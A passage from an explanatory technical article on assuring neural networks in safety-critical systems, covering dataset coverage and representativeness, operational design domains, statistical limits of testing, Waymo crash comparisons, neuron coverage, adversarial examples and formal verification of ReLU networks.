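Stefani and colleagues state that their constraints discard no safety-relevant combination, but the rule about aircraft moving apart seems to contradict this. Suppose an aircraft is 20 feet below another and descending at 5 feet per second, with ten seconds left. The two are moving apart, so the rule removes the encounter, but they will pass with only 70 feet between them, which is a near miss. The earlier and much larger reduction is also open to question. Each combination left after it represents 288 original ones, which differ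 in the previous advice and in whether the intruder is climbing, level or descending. A network could respond well to one of these and badly to another. An assessor who receives a coverage figure therefore needs to examine the exclusions at least as closely as the percentage. The researchers also stress that a data point in a bin shows that someone tried that region, but does not show that the network gives the right advice there.

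### Realistic proportions

The other DLR paper measures representativeness, for the same vertical system and a horizontal counterpart. For each parameter, Stefani and colleagues compare the share of the data in each bin with the share it ought to have. Their main measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where P(x) is the target share of bin x and Q(x) its share in the data. D is zero when the two match. If half of all driving takes place at night but only 10% of the images do, D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. The researchers propose, as a rule of thumb, to call values below 0.05 excellent and values of 0.5 or more a failure.

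Data can cover nearly all of a variable's range and still be distributed very differently from the target. In the vertical system's data, the time left until closest approach filled every bin and scored 0.0002. The height difference filled about 90% of its bins but scored 1.04, because most of the simulated encounters had height differences of less than 500 feet, while the target distribution extends evenly across 2,800 feet in both directions.

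How badly the height data fail to match the target distribution depends on the measure. Another measure, Cramér's V, rated the same data "good". The older chi-squared test rejected even the nearly perfect time data, because with so many rows even tiny deviations are statistically significant. The choice of target matters more than the measure. The researchers had no records of real encounters, so they chose the target distributions by expert judgement, and they acknowledge that real encounters cluster at small height differences. Some of the mismatch may therefore be due to a poorly chosen target. EASA also names the lack of reliable information about real distributions as one of the major difficulties in assessing data, and expects extensive expert work in most cases.

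Developers sometimes make their data unrepresentative on purpose. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair. A representative set of 10,000 pedestrians contains about ten wheelchair users, which is too few to train on or to tell whether the detector misses 5% or 20% of them. A developer might collect more examples until wheelchair users make up a tenth of the set. Abrecht and colleagues explain that risk depends on severity as well as frequency, but ordinary training accounts only for frequency because it gives every example equal weight. Adding examples of severe cases makes training account for severity too.

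The enriched set is more complete but less representative, and the two sets give different results for the same network. If the detector misses 1% of people on foot and 20% of wheelchair users, it misses 1.02% of pedestrians in the representative set and 2.9% in the enriched one. A developer can convert one figure into the other only by knowing how common wheelchair users really are. The separate rates are more useful to an assessor than either average, since an assessor who sees only the 1.02% can't tell that the detector misses one wheelchair user in five. EASA asks in its guidance that data follow "the right distribution", which seems to allow enrichment if the developer states the intended mix beforehand. Abrecht and colleagues warn that extra data for a neglected group can change the network's performance on the others, so the developer needs to remeasure those too.

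### Drawing the boundary from recorded data

Experts may not be able to write a good ODD in advance, especially where parameters depend on each other in complicated ways. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose deriving it from recorded operation instead. They place a bell-shaped hill on every recorded state, with a height of 1 at the state itself and falling towards 0 with distance. If the hills around a new condition x have heights α₁, α₂ and so on at that point, the degree to which x belongs to the ODD is

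α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…

Two hills with heights of 0.6 and 0.5 thus give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition counts as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. The researchers used held-back recorded states to set this threshold so that the ODD wrongly excludes about 10% of similar valid states. The typical distance between neighbouring states determines the width of the hills.

They tried this on the two collision-avoidance systems, whose true ODDs they knew, using 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. More than 99% of the conditions that the derived ODDs accepted were in the true ODDs. At the chosen threshold, however, the derived ODDs contained only 59% of the valid test conditions for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recordings didn't cover the rest. A simpler method is to draw the smallest convex shape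 around all the data, like a rubber band around pins. When the researchers removed a region from the vertical data, this shape accepted 55% of the test points from the missing region, compared with 4% for their own method.

These errors mostly make the boundary too cautious, which is better than making it too permissive. But the method finds where data is dense, which isn't necessarily where the system is safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the ODD includes dangerous conditions that occur in the recordings and excludes harmless ones that don't. If developers draw an ODD around a dataset and then check the same dataset for coverage of that ODD, the check is circular and the dataset will naturally do well. The derived boundary is more useful for judging other data, or for showing experts where their own list disagrees with experience.

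### Situations that no list contains

These methods can only count conditions that somebody has listed or recorded. Koopman (2018), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Software Risk and Autonomy* that conditions nobody has listed or recorded may account for most of the risk in self-driving cars. He supposes that a car meets an unsafe surprise once in a million miles, and that its developers drive a billion test miles and fix every problem they meet. How much safer the car becomes depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. The table shows his two cases, with the number of kinds met calculated assuming that surprises occur independently.

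| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between meetings with one given kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises met during testing | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds met at least once | practically all | about 995 |
| Kinds met exactly once | practically none | about 990 |
| Average distance between surprises after all the fixes | no surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million miles |

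In the second case, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand repairs make the car 1% better. Each remaining kind of problem is so rare that a driver would probably never meet it, but together these problems are about as dangerous as before. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare events account for this much of the total. Koopman's summary of the argument, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety simply by driving the car and fixing each failure.

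The numbers are illustrative, and Koopman puts a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide about the real world. The arithmetic also assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise. Networks generalise to some extent, so training on one overturned lorry may help with others. If each repair fixed 50 related kinds, the thousand repairs would remove about half of the surprises, and the car would go two million miles between surprises. That is a real but modest gain for a billion miles of driving. The disagreement is therefore about how far a repair generalises, which developers can measure by testing a retrained network on cases similar to the one they added.

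One reason to expect a very large number of kinds of surprise is that familiar objects can combine to produce them. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives the example of a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, all of which appear in any good training set. If the pole is fixed in the ground and a person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. A list of objects would not show that one of these cases was missing, and pairwise coverage would not help unless someone had thought to include how the sign is held as a condition.

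Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, whether or not people find it unusual. For example, a heavy winter coat is an edge case for a network trained only on images taken in summer.

It is possible to estimate how much of the world a dataset has missed without knowing what is missing. The method is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose developers sort a million recorded scenes into kinds and find 2,000 kinds that appear exactly once. The estimated share of future scenes that will be of a kind never seen before is

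N₁ / N = 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.2%,

where N₁ is the number of kinds seen once and N the number of scenes. To see why, take one scene out of the million at random. In 2,000 cases out of a million, no other scene of its kind remains, so the scene would have been new to a network trained on all the others. The next scene on the road is in almost the same position. A rate of 0.2% means one new kind in every 500 scenes. If a car meets a fresh scene every ten seconds, that is about one every 83 minutes.

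Developers can also use the estimate to tell which of Koopman's two cases they are in. With 100,000 kinds of surprise, about 990 of the thousand surprises in the test log are the only ones of their kind, so about 99% of future surprises will be new. With 100 kinds, practically none in the log are the only ones of their kind, so practically no future surprises will be new. If most of the problems in a log occurred only once, fixing them will probably achieve little.

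The method assumes independent scenes, but consecutive video frames are not independent. A million frames at 30 per second cover only about nine hours of driving, and every situation appears in dozens of them, so almost nothing appears exactly once and the estimate falls to nearly zero. The result also depends on how finely people sort the scenes. No scene counts as new if the only kinds are "day" and "night", and every scene does if each is its own kind. Developers need to fix the sorting rules before they count, preferably according to differences that change what the car should do. Even then, 0.2% is the share of scenes that are new, and most of them may be harmless. Developers need separate tests to measure how often the network fails.

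### Wrong labels, false cues and changed conditions

A dataset with every combination in the right proportion can still teach a network the wrong thing if its labels are wrong. For object detection, people label each object in an image by drawing a box around it and naming it. The National Academies committee lists missing boxes, badly placed boxes and wrong names among the causes of poor performance. Abrecht and colleagues point out that small amounts of such error in the training labels can help a network generalise, but that errors in the test labels make the evaluation unreliable.

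Suppose test images contain 10,000 pedestrians and the annotators overlook 100 of them, mostly distant figures in the dark. The detector misses those 100 and also 200 of the 9,900 labeled pedestrians. Its measured miss rate is 2.0%, but the true rate is 3.0%. Images that are hard for people tend to be hard for networks too, so the measured miss rate is likely to be too low. A second team of annotators would help only if it could see more than the first, for instance by using a laser scan of the scene.

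A model can learn a false cue from correctly labelled data. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Training favours any cue that reduces error. If 95% of the bears in a collection stand in snow and 5% of the dogs do, the rule "snow means bear" is right 95% of the time. It will be right just as often on a test set from the same collection, so an ordinary test doesn't expose it. A check of pairs would expose it, because it requires bears without snow and dogs with it, but only if somebody has listed the background as a condition. According to EASA's guidance, nobody can codify all possible backgrounds.

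Similarly, Koopman reports that his team found an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data had no rain or construction sites.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can make a once adequate dataset inadequate, even if no new kind of object appears. If the detector that misses 1% of people on foot and 20% of wheelchair users is installed in a shuttle bus at a hospital where one pedestrian in 20 uses a wheelchair, its overall miss rate rises from 1.02% to 1.95%, although the network and the types of pedestrian are the same. The National Academies describe the same effect in medical imaging when a system trained on data from patients at a university hospital is used at a veterans' hospital or with a rural population.

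Other shifts come from the equipment and from time. A new camera model or different image processing changes the pixels even when the street is the same, and sensors age. Electric scooters appeared on the roads after many detection datasets were finished, and Abrecht and colleagues expect a network trained on those datasets to classify the riders as pedestrians. That could be a serious mistake for planning, since a scooter moves several times faster than a person walking. A claim that a dataset represents operating conditions therefore needs checking again during the life of the product.

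### Collecting, mining and simulating

The most direct remedy is to collect the missing data. The DLR coverage method lists the combinations that have no data, and for VerticalCAS it found 74,415. Simulating them all is feasible when an encounter consists of a few numbers, but photographs of pedestrians would require staging or finding each scene. Targeted data can also make a boundary more accurate. When Christensen and colleagues gave their method recorded states from the region it should exclude, the share of other points from that region that it wrongly accepted fell from 4.2% to 0.55%, but this depended on knowing which region to exclude.

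Fleet mining searches recordings from cars already on the road for rare cases, and it can cover far more miles than test drivers can. Suppose a million customers' cars each drive 10,000 miles a year and, as in Koopman's example, there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring on average once in 100 billion miles. The fleet would take ten years to encounter each kind once on average, and about 37% of the kinds would still not have occurred by then. If engineers perfectly fixed every kind the fleet encountered, the average distance between surprises would rise from one million miles to 2.7 million.

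Real fleets would probably do worse. Cars can't upload everything they record, so software must choose what to send. If it selects moments when the network's confidence is low, it will miss those when the network is wrong but its confidence is high, and Koopman warns that learned systems tend to be overconfident on edge cases. Finding a case doesn't guarantee a fix either, and robotaxis, for example, continued to have trouble with school buses. Koopman thinks the industry has in effect accepted that it can't collect every case. He expects that collecting enough to leave a tolerable risk will take at least a decade, if it is possible at all.

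Synthetic data can supply rare cases without waiting for them to occur. A simulator can generate a thousand scenes of a child running into the road at dusk without endangering anyone, and the labels are exact because the program sets each child's position. It can also change one thing at a time. Abrecht and colleagues cite an analysis in which changing the attributes of a computer-generated pedestrian strongly affected whether a detector found it, and such effects would be very hard to isolate in street photographs. But Koopman notes that simulation only tests things someone has thought of, so it fills only the gaps people already know about.

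Simulated images also differ from real ones in ways that may affect a network but not a person, such as sensor noise or the way wet cloth reflects headlights. The National Academies call this mismatch sim-to-real shift. A network could do well on simulated dusk partly because the images are cleaner than real ones. Even when the inputs are just numbers, a simulation reflects the choices of the people who programmed it. In the DLR data, the aircraft began its avoidance manoeuvre about 30 seconds before closest approach in every run because the researchers had programmed it that way.

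Developers can measure part of this gap by rebuilding some recorded scenes in the simulator, running the network on both versions and comparing the errors scene by scene. If the network misses 2% of pedestrians in the simulated versions and 6% in the recordings, simulated results for other scenes deserve little trust. Close agreement is encouraging, but developers can check it only on scenes they were able to record, and they use simulation mainly for the others. Under EASA's guidance, test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data as a complement where appropriate, for instance at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. The guidance makes an exception for networks that imitate an existing high-fidelity model, because that model supplies the right answers.

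If none of this produces enough data, developers can shrink the ODD, as Kaakai and colleagues did when they limited their take-off network to altitudes above sea level. The system must then detect when it is leaving those conditions, which may depend on another fallible sensor. Shrinking the ODD works best for conditions that are easy to name and detect, such as night, altitude or snow. A robotaxi company can't use it to exclude people holding stop signs from the streets it serves.

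## Testing a trained model

A network can process a test image in a few milliseconds, but testers also need a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether the network's answer is right. For the thrust-reverser code, the expression "A and (B or C)" serves as the oracle. A pedestrian detector has no complete specification, so its testers need another way to judge its answers.

### Labels, second opinions and mirror images

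The usual oracle is a label that a person has attached to the image. Some labels are wrong, and labelling is slow. Butler and Finelli pointed out that a test often takes much longer than running the program in normal use, because testers also have to check each answer. An annotator who needs ten seconds per image would take about 2,800 hours to label a million images, while a graphics processor could run them through the network in an afternoon.

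A second detector can reduce the amount of labelling needed. Testers run both detectors on the same unlabelled images and examine only the images on which the detectors disagree, since at least one must be wrong there. Suppose the images contain 10,000 pedestrians, each detector misses 200, and 150 of those are missed by both. The testers will find the 100 pedestrians that only one detector missed, but not the 150 that both missed. Networks trained on similar data are likely to make the same mistakes. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, reviewed 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 and found none that focused on defence against common cause failure, in which a single cause makes several components fail at once.

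In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should change the correct output predictably, then compares the two outputs. This requires no labels or second system. For example, if a detector draws a box around a pedestrian from column 200 to column 260 of an image 1,000 pixels wide, the box in the mirror image should run from column 740 to column 800. If the detector finds nothing there, the tester knows it was wrong about at least one of the images, even without knowing which. The earlier rules about shifting an image or adding snow work the same way, except that the output should stay the same.

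The tester must choose changes that have the expected effect. Mirroring a street reverses the writing on signs and moves traffic to the other side of the road, so it is a fair test of finding people but not of reading signs or steering. As with the rules about shifting and snow, a detector that misses a wheelchair user in both images still passes.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a tester has a good oracle, runs n independent trials and sees no failure. If the system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the tester can rule out every p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives

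p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

A thousand trials without a failure support a claim of at most three failures per thousand trials. By the same arithmetic, supporting a claim of at most one failure in a billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure.

The bound applies only to the mix of inputs in the test. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines the failure probability as the sum of O(x) over every input x that the network gets wrong, where O(x) is the probability of meeting x in operation. This is the "probability of failure on demand" in IEC 61508. If testers use mostly daytime images for a car that drives mostly at night, they measure a different sum.

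Trials also have to be independent, and consecutive video frames are not. If a detector gives 300,000 correct answers on frames that show 10,000 different pedestrians for a second each, the number of independent trials is closer to 10,000, and the bound is about 3 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. An imperfect oracle also weakens the bound, which doubles to 6/n if annotators notice only half of the failures.

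Finally, the software must not change, and developers must not use the test to choose it. A version can be just bad enough to have a 5% chance of a clean record. If developers try twenty such versions on fresh samples and release the first that passes, they have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of releasing one and reporting 95% confidence in it, even though it probably passed by luck.

Developers cannot avoid the long test by repairing each failure and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli examined this approach with data from an experiment on six programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They assumed each program's trend would continue until the program had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even then, finding the last bug that needed repair would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years,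 depending on the program. Retraining a network on its failures has the same problem, as Koopman showed with his arithmetic about rare surprises.

Slow systems are an exception because a program that receives one input a day has few opportunities to fail. A tester who can try ten inputs a second would need only 1.3 years, on average, to see a failure at the same target rate. For a network that reads one medical scan a day, however, this test requires about 420 million representative and independent scans, with reliable answers to check the network's output against. Labelling them at ten seconds each would take more than a million hours.

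### 271 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. Their benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the report's best-known figure, 275 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. They found that demonstrating some claims would take hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

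The robotaxi company Waymo had driven almost the same distance, 271.3 million miles, without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This does not settle the question about deaths. The benchmark rate implies about three deaths over that distance, so even zero deaths would only just reach 95% confidence. Waymo itself considers the mileage too small for a conclusion about deaths and reports them only in combination with serious injuries.

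The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo compares its crashes with police records from the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US organisation funded by insurers, used a different method in *Rise of the machines*. Because companies must report even tiny scrapes involving driverless technology, while human drivers often report nothing, they read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% met that standard. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of the crashes that met it, in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

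| Study and type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Waymo: airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Waymo: any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Teoh and colleagues: police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Teoh and colleagues: injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

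The first row is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A true average of six could easily produce only three crashes by chance. But even an average of nine, roughly the highest compatible with three crashes, would be less than a sixth of 58.

The size of Waymo's safety advantage depends on the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo puts human drivers at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put them at 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate for unreported crashes and concentrates on the busy areas its cars serve, whereas Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban region, including Oakland. Waymo finds that its cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and Teoh and colleagues find 76% fewer. Waymo's own figure for its cars, 0.67, is about half of even the lower human rate.

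Part of the reduction in injuries is due to empty cars rather than driving skill, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had no one inside to be hurt. But airbags deploy in empty cars too, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by a similar amount. Teoh and colleagues caution that crashing less often than humans does not make a system "safe", since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Their mileage figures come from Waymo, because no rule requires companies to publish them and other companies publish little or nothing.

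These results come from a series of software versions driving on city streets with little snow. Waymo pools all its releases, partly because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. Suppose one release stays in service for ten weeks while the fleet drives four million miles a week. If it has no serious crashes in those 40 million miles, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.075 per million miles on its serious crash rate, well below the human rate of 0.21. If it also has no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate is 7.5 per 100 million miles, about seven times the benchmark. An operator could therefore learn something about serious injuries from a single release but almost nothing about deaths, and the next update would restart the count unless the developers could show that the old evidence still applied.

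Waymo's crash figures are evidence about the whole service, including its conventional software, its choice of streets and the remote staff who advise the cars. They don't give a failure rate for any network in the car. If the camera network misses a pedestrian and another sensor detects them, the error doesn't appear in the figures. Waymo uses a separate safety case, rather than the crash figures, to decide before deployment whether a new release is safe enough.

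### From missed images to missed signs

Tests of a network usually count wrong answers to single images, while safety targets concern hours, flights or landings. The conversion depends on how many wrong answers it takes to cause harm. Butler and Finelli use the simplest model, in which one wrong output is enough. If a system receives K inputs an hour, its chance of failing within t hours is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ.

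A model that processes ten inputs a second will process 360,000 during a ten-hour flight. To keep the probability of an error during the flight at one in a billion, the probability of an error on each input would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. No image detector is nearly that reliable, so designers make systems combine several images before acting.

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) works through an example from aviation. A system on a taxiing aircraft uses a camera and a neural network to detect No Entry signs and warn a distracted crew. The network processes 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and conventional code confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. The safety analysis allows the detection component to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The limit is lenient because the pilots also look for signs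 and the analysis classes a missing alert as a minor failure.

The system misses a sign when the network misses it in seven or more images. If every image has the same miss probability p and the misses are independent, this happens with probability

P = Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. At p = 0.1, the result is about 1 in 20,000, comfortably within the limit. The system would reach the limit at p ≈ 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten thus seems good enough.

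But misses tend to occur in successive images, as with the pedestrian detector. If mud covers half of a sign, for instance, the network may miss it in several images in a row. The table compares three ways in which a network could miss 10% of images. The hourly rates use Pai's averages of two signs and four hours per flight.

| How the misses fall | Chance of missing a sign | Rate per flight hour |
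|---|---|---|
| Independently, 10% in every image | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| In 90% of images for one sign in 100, and in 9.2% for the rest | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| In all 12 images of a sign or in none | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 |

In the middle row, only one sign in a hundred is difficult, yet the system misses signs 50 times as often as the limit allows. A tester who measured the miss rate on unrelated photographs would get the same 10% in all three cases.

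Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. He defends the calculation as a way to set requirements but says that testers must not use it to verify that the system meets them. The table shows that the 10% requirement alone is not sufficient, so testers also have to check the limit on missed signs directly. By the 3/n rule, they could do this with 15,000 independent approaches and no missed signs. That number is large but achievable, especially compared with the number needed to check a limit on catastrophic failures. Pai also calculates that checking the error rate on single images to within 1.2 percentage points takes at least 26,393 independent samples, and twelve images from one approach would not count as twelve independent samples.

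### Counting active neurons

When testers can't run enough trials, they may try to choose more informative ones. Structural coverage helps them do this for hand-written code by showing which branches no test has reached, and neuron coverage is an attempt to do the same for networks. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer computes. It counts as covered if at least one test pushes it above a chosen threshold, and neuron coverage is the fraction of neurons covered. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons. The first test image activates 300, and the second activates 320, including 240 of the first 300. Together they cover 380 neurons, or 38%.

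Neuron coverage became popular through DeepXplore, a testing tool that researchers at Columbia and Lehigh universities presented in 2017. DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and searches for changes to an input that make them disagree, while trying to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. Its developers reported thousands of wrong answers in 15 networks. They argued that neuron coverage, unlike code coverage, shows how thoroughly a test set exercises a network. However, the disagreements between networks exposed the errors, so finding many errors does not show that coverage helped.

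Other researchers refined the measure. One version divides each neuron's range of values into intervals and counts how many the tests reach, and another adapts MC/DC to the layers of a network. Bensalem and colleagues argue that all these measures assume that active neurons represent what the network does. The researchers object that neurons lack the clear meaning of program variables and that coverage correlates only weakly with defects. In 2020 Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the assumption by making higher coverage an explicit goal of programs that search for inputs the network gets wrong. The resulting test sets exposed fewer errors, looked less natural and favoured certain output classes. High neuron coverage is therefore weak evidence of a thorough test, though very low coverage may still reveal that the test images are all alike.

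Part of the problem is that a meaningless pattern of pixels can activate a rarely used neuron as well as a real street can. Distribution-aware testing tries to keep test inputs realistic. Testers train a second model on the original data to estimate how plausible a new image is, then discard or avoid implausible ones. Bensalem and colleagues think this finds more meaningful faults but guarantees nothing. It could also discard a useful test, since the second model may rate an image of a person in a wheelchair as implausible if its training data contained few such images. The 2026 work at DLR counts combinations of operating conditions instead of neurons, and an assessor can at least discuss what those combinations mean.

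### Searching for the worst input

The adversarial examples that Karpathy mentioned are failures found by searching near an input that the network gets right. The calculation that training uses to adjust the weights can guide this search, because it can also show how each pixel affects the output.

A simplified case shows why tiny changes to an image can fool a network. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the network's score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Suppose an image has 100 by 100 pixels, each with a weight of +0.001 or −0.001. An attacker changes every pixel by two brightness levels out of 256, in the direction that lowers the score. Each change lowers the score by only 0.002, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 20. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically shift by about 0.002 × √10,000 = 0.2. Such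 random noise would practically never defeat a detector with a safety margin of 5, but the attacker easily would. In a real network some ReLUs do switch, so attackers take small steps and recalculate the pixel weights after each one.

This also explains how a network can do very well in random tests and still be easy to fool. An adversarial example shows that a failure exists but not how often it will occur. If a pattern of changed pixels never arises on the road, its O(x) is zero and it adds nothing to the failure probability. An attacker who can put the pattern in front of the camera changes O(x), and a record of ordinary driving without failures then offers no protection. An assessor therefore needs to know whether anyone could tamper with the inputs before deciding how much weight to give these failures.

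A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because a better search might find one. Only a proof can show that no change up to a given size causes a failure. Bensalem and colleagues note that safety engineers sometimes argue that a conventional program may be free of faults, but think this argument can't be made for networks used in the real world, because failures are too easy to find. Evidence about a network must therefore address how often it fails and what happens when it does.

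### Crashes in simulation

Engineers can search for dangerous situations as well as dangerous changes to an image's pixels. In a simulator, they can vary a pedestrian's starting point and walking speed, the car's speed and the position of a parked van, and use a program to search for the combination that brings the car closest to a collision. Bensalem and colleagues recommend using simulation to find the critical scenarios and repeating only those with physical equipment, which is far more expensive. They add that somebody must show that the differences between simulated and real data do not matter.

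In 2020, Fremont and colleagues repeated simulated scenarios with a real self-driving car at a closed test site. Roughly six in ten of the scenarios that had been unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and more than nine in ten of the safe ones were safe there too. There were few runs, and the results apply to one car and one simulator, but they suggest that simulated failures are worth checking physically even though many will not recur. Scenarios that are safe in simulation but dangerous in reality are more worrying, because engineers who repeat only the simulated failures will not find them. If 10,000 scenarios are safe in simulation and only 2% of those are dangerous in reality, these engineers will miss 200 dangerous scenarios.

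Simulation can also replay real accidents. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its system for one of the drivers. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Human crashes are a sensible source of scenarios because nobody had to imagine them, but they leave out mistakes that only a machine would make. Engineers also can't restage the fatal crashes to check the result, so how far to trust it depends on how well the simulator predicts events they can check, such as emergency braking on a test track.

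## Proving properties of a network

A test shows what a network does with one input, while a proof covers a whole region of inputs, including all those that nobody will ever run. Whoever wants a proof has to define two sets: a set X of inputs and a set Y of outputs that count as safe. If f is the function that the network computes, the claim is

f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X.

Goodloe uses the same pair of conditions for conventional programs, with ψ describing X and φ describing Y. A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and the two sets as input. It reports either that the property holds, that it fails, with an input that breaks it (a counterexample), or that the result is "unknown". Kwiatkowska and Zhang, in *When to Trust AI*, call a verifier sound if the properties it reports as proved do hold, and complete if it never returns "unknown" and the violations it reports are real.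 An unsound verifier can put a false proof into a safety case.

Nobody can write down a precise definition of "there is a pedestrian in this image", so *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) focuses on narrower properties that people can write down. For example, a factory robot should never exceed a speed limit, and a collision-avoidance network should turn the aircraft right if another approaches from the left.

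### A proof by hand

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and computes

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The claim is that y never exceeds 3. A tester could try a million inputs and never see a value above 2, but this would not rule out a higher value at an untested input.

The simplest proof method is interval arithmetic, which carries ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so the first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2. The second ReLU's output has the same range, so y lies between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The first ReLU outputs 2 only if x₂ is 1 and the second only if x₂ is −1, so they cannot both output 2, but interval arithmetic does not account for both receiving the same x₂.

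The alternative is to split the problem into cases according to whether each ReLU is on or off. In each case, the network becomes a linear formula.

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Formula for y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2x₁ | 2 |
| positive | negative | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| negative | positive | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

Every input belongs to one of the four cases (a sum of exactly zero can go in either), so the true maximum is 2, which proves the claim.

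Branch and bound combines the two methods by splitting only where the bound is too loose. We first split on the first ReLU. If it is off, y equals the output of the second ReLU, which interval arithmetic already limits to 2, so the sign of x₁ − x₂ doesn't matter. If it is on, interval arithmetic still gives 4, and we need a second split. The proof therefore needs three cases instead of four. In a network with hundreds of ReLUs, proving the bound early in one branch can eliminate an enormous number of cases.

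Better bounds make more cuts possible. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, the line is z/2 + 1. Applying it to both ReLUs gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

This time x₂ cancels out, because the bound is a formula in the inputs rather than a number. The bound proves the claim without splitting, but only barely, and a claim that y never exceeds 2.5 would still need a split. Verifiers apply the same idea, called bound propagation, to deep networks by computing a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound for each value, layer by layer. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign within X needs no approximation. For the others, as Kwiatkowska and Zhang explain, the lower bound can have any slope between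 0 and 1, and some verifiers search for the slopes that give the tightest final bound.

### Logic puzzles in disguise

The number of cases can double with every ReLU, though good bounds usually rule out most of these cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) state in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method has a manageable running time in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

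Verifying networks is hard in general because a network can represent a logic puzzle. Let a, b and c be 1 if certain statements are true and 0 if they are false. The rule "a or b or c" is broken only when all three are 0, which is also the only case where ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 rather than 0. Adding up one such ReLU for every rule counts the broken rules, so if all inputs are 0 or 1, the total can be 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Inputs might also take values such as 0.5, but a second output can detect these, since x − ReLU(2x − 1) is positive exactly when x is strictly between 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every puzzle of this kind, and decades of research have not produced a program that can solve them all quickly.

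Trained networks are rarely as hard to verify as problems designed to be difficult, so researchers have to find out by experiment what they can prove in practice. Since 2017, the standard benchmark has been a small family of aircraft networks.

### The 45 networks of ACAS Xu

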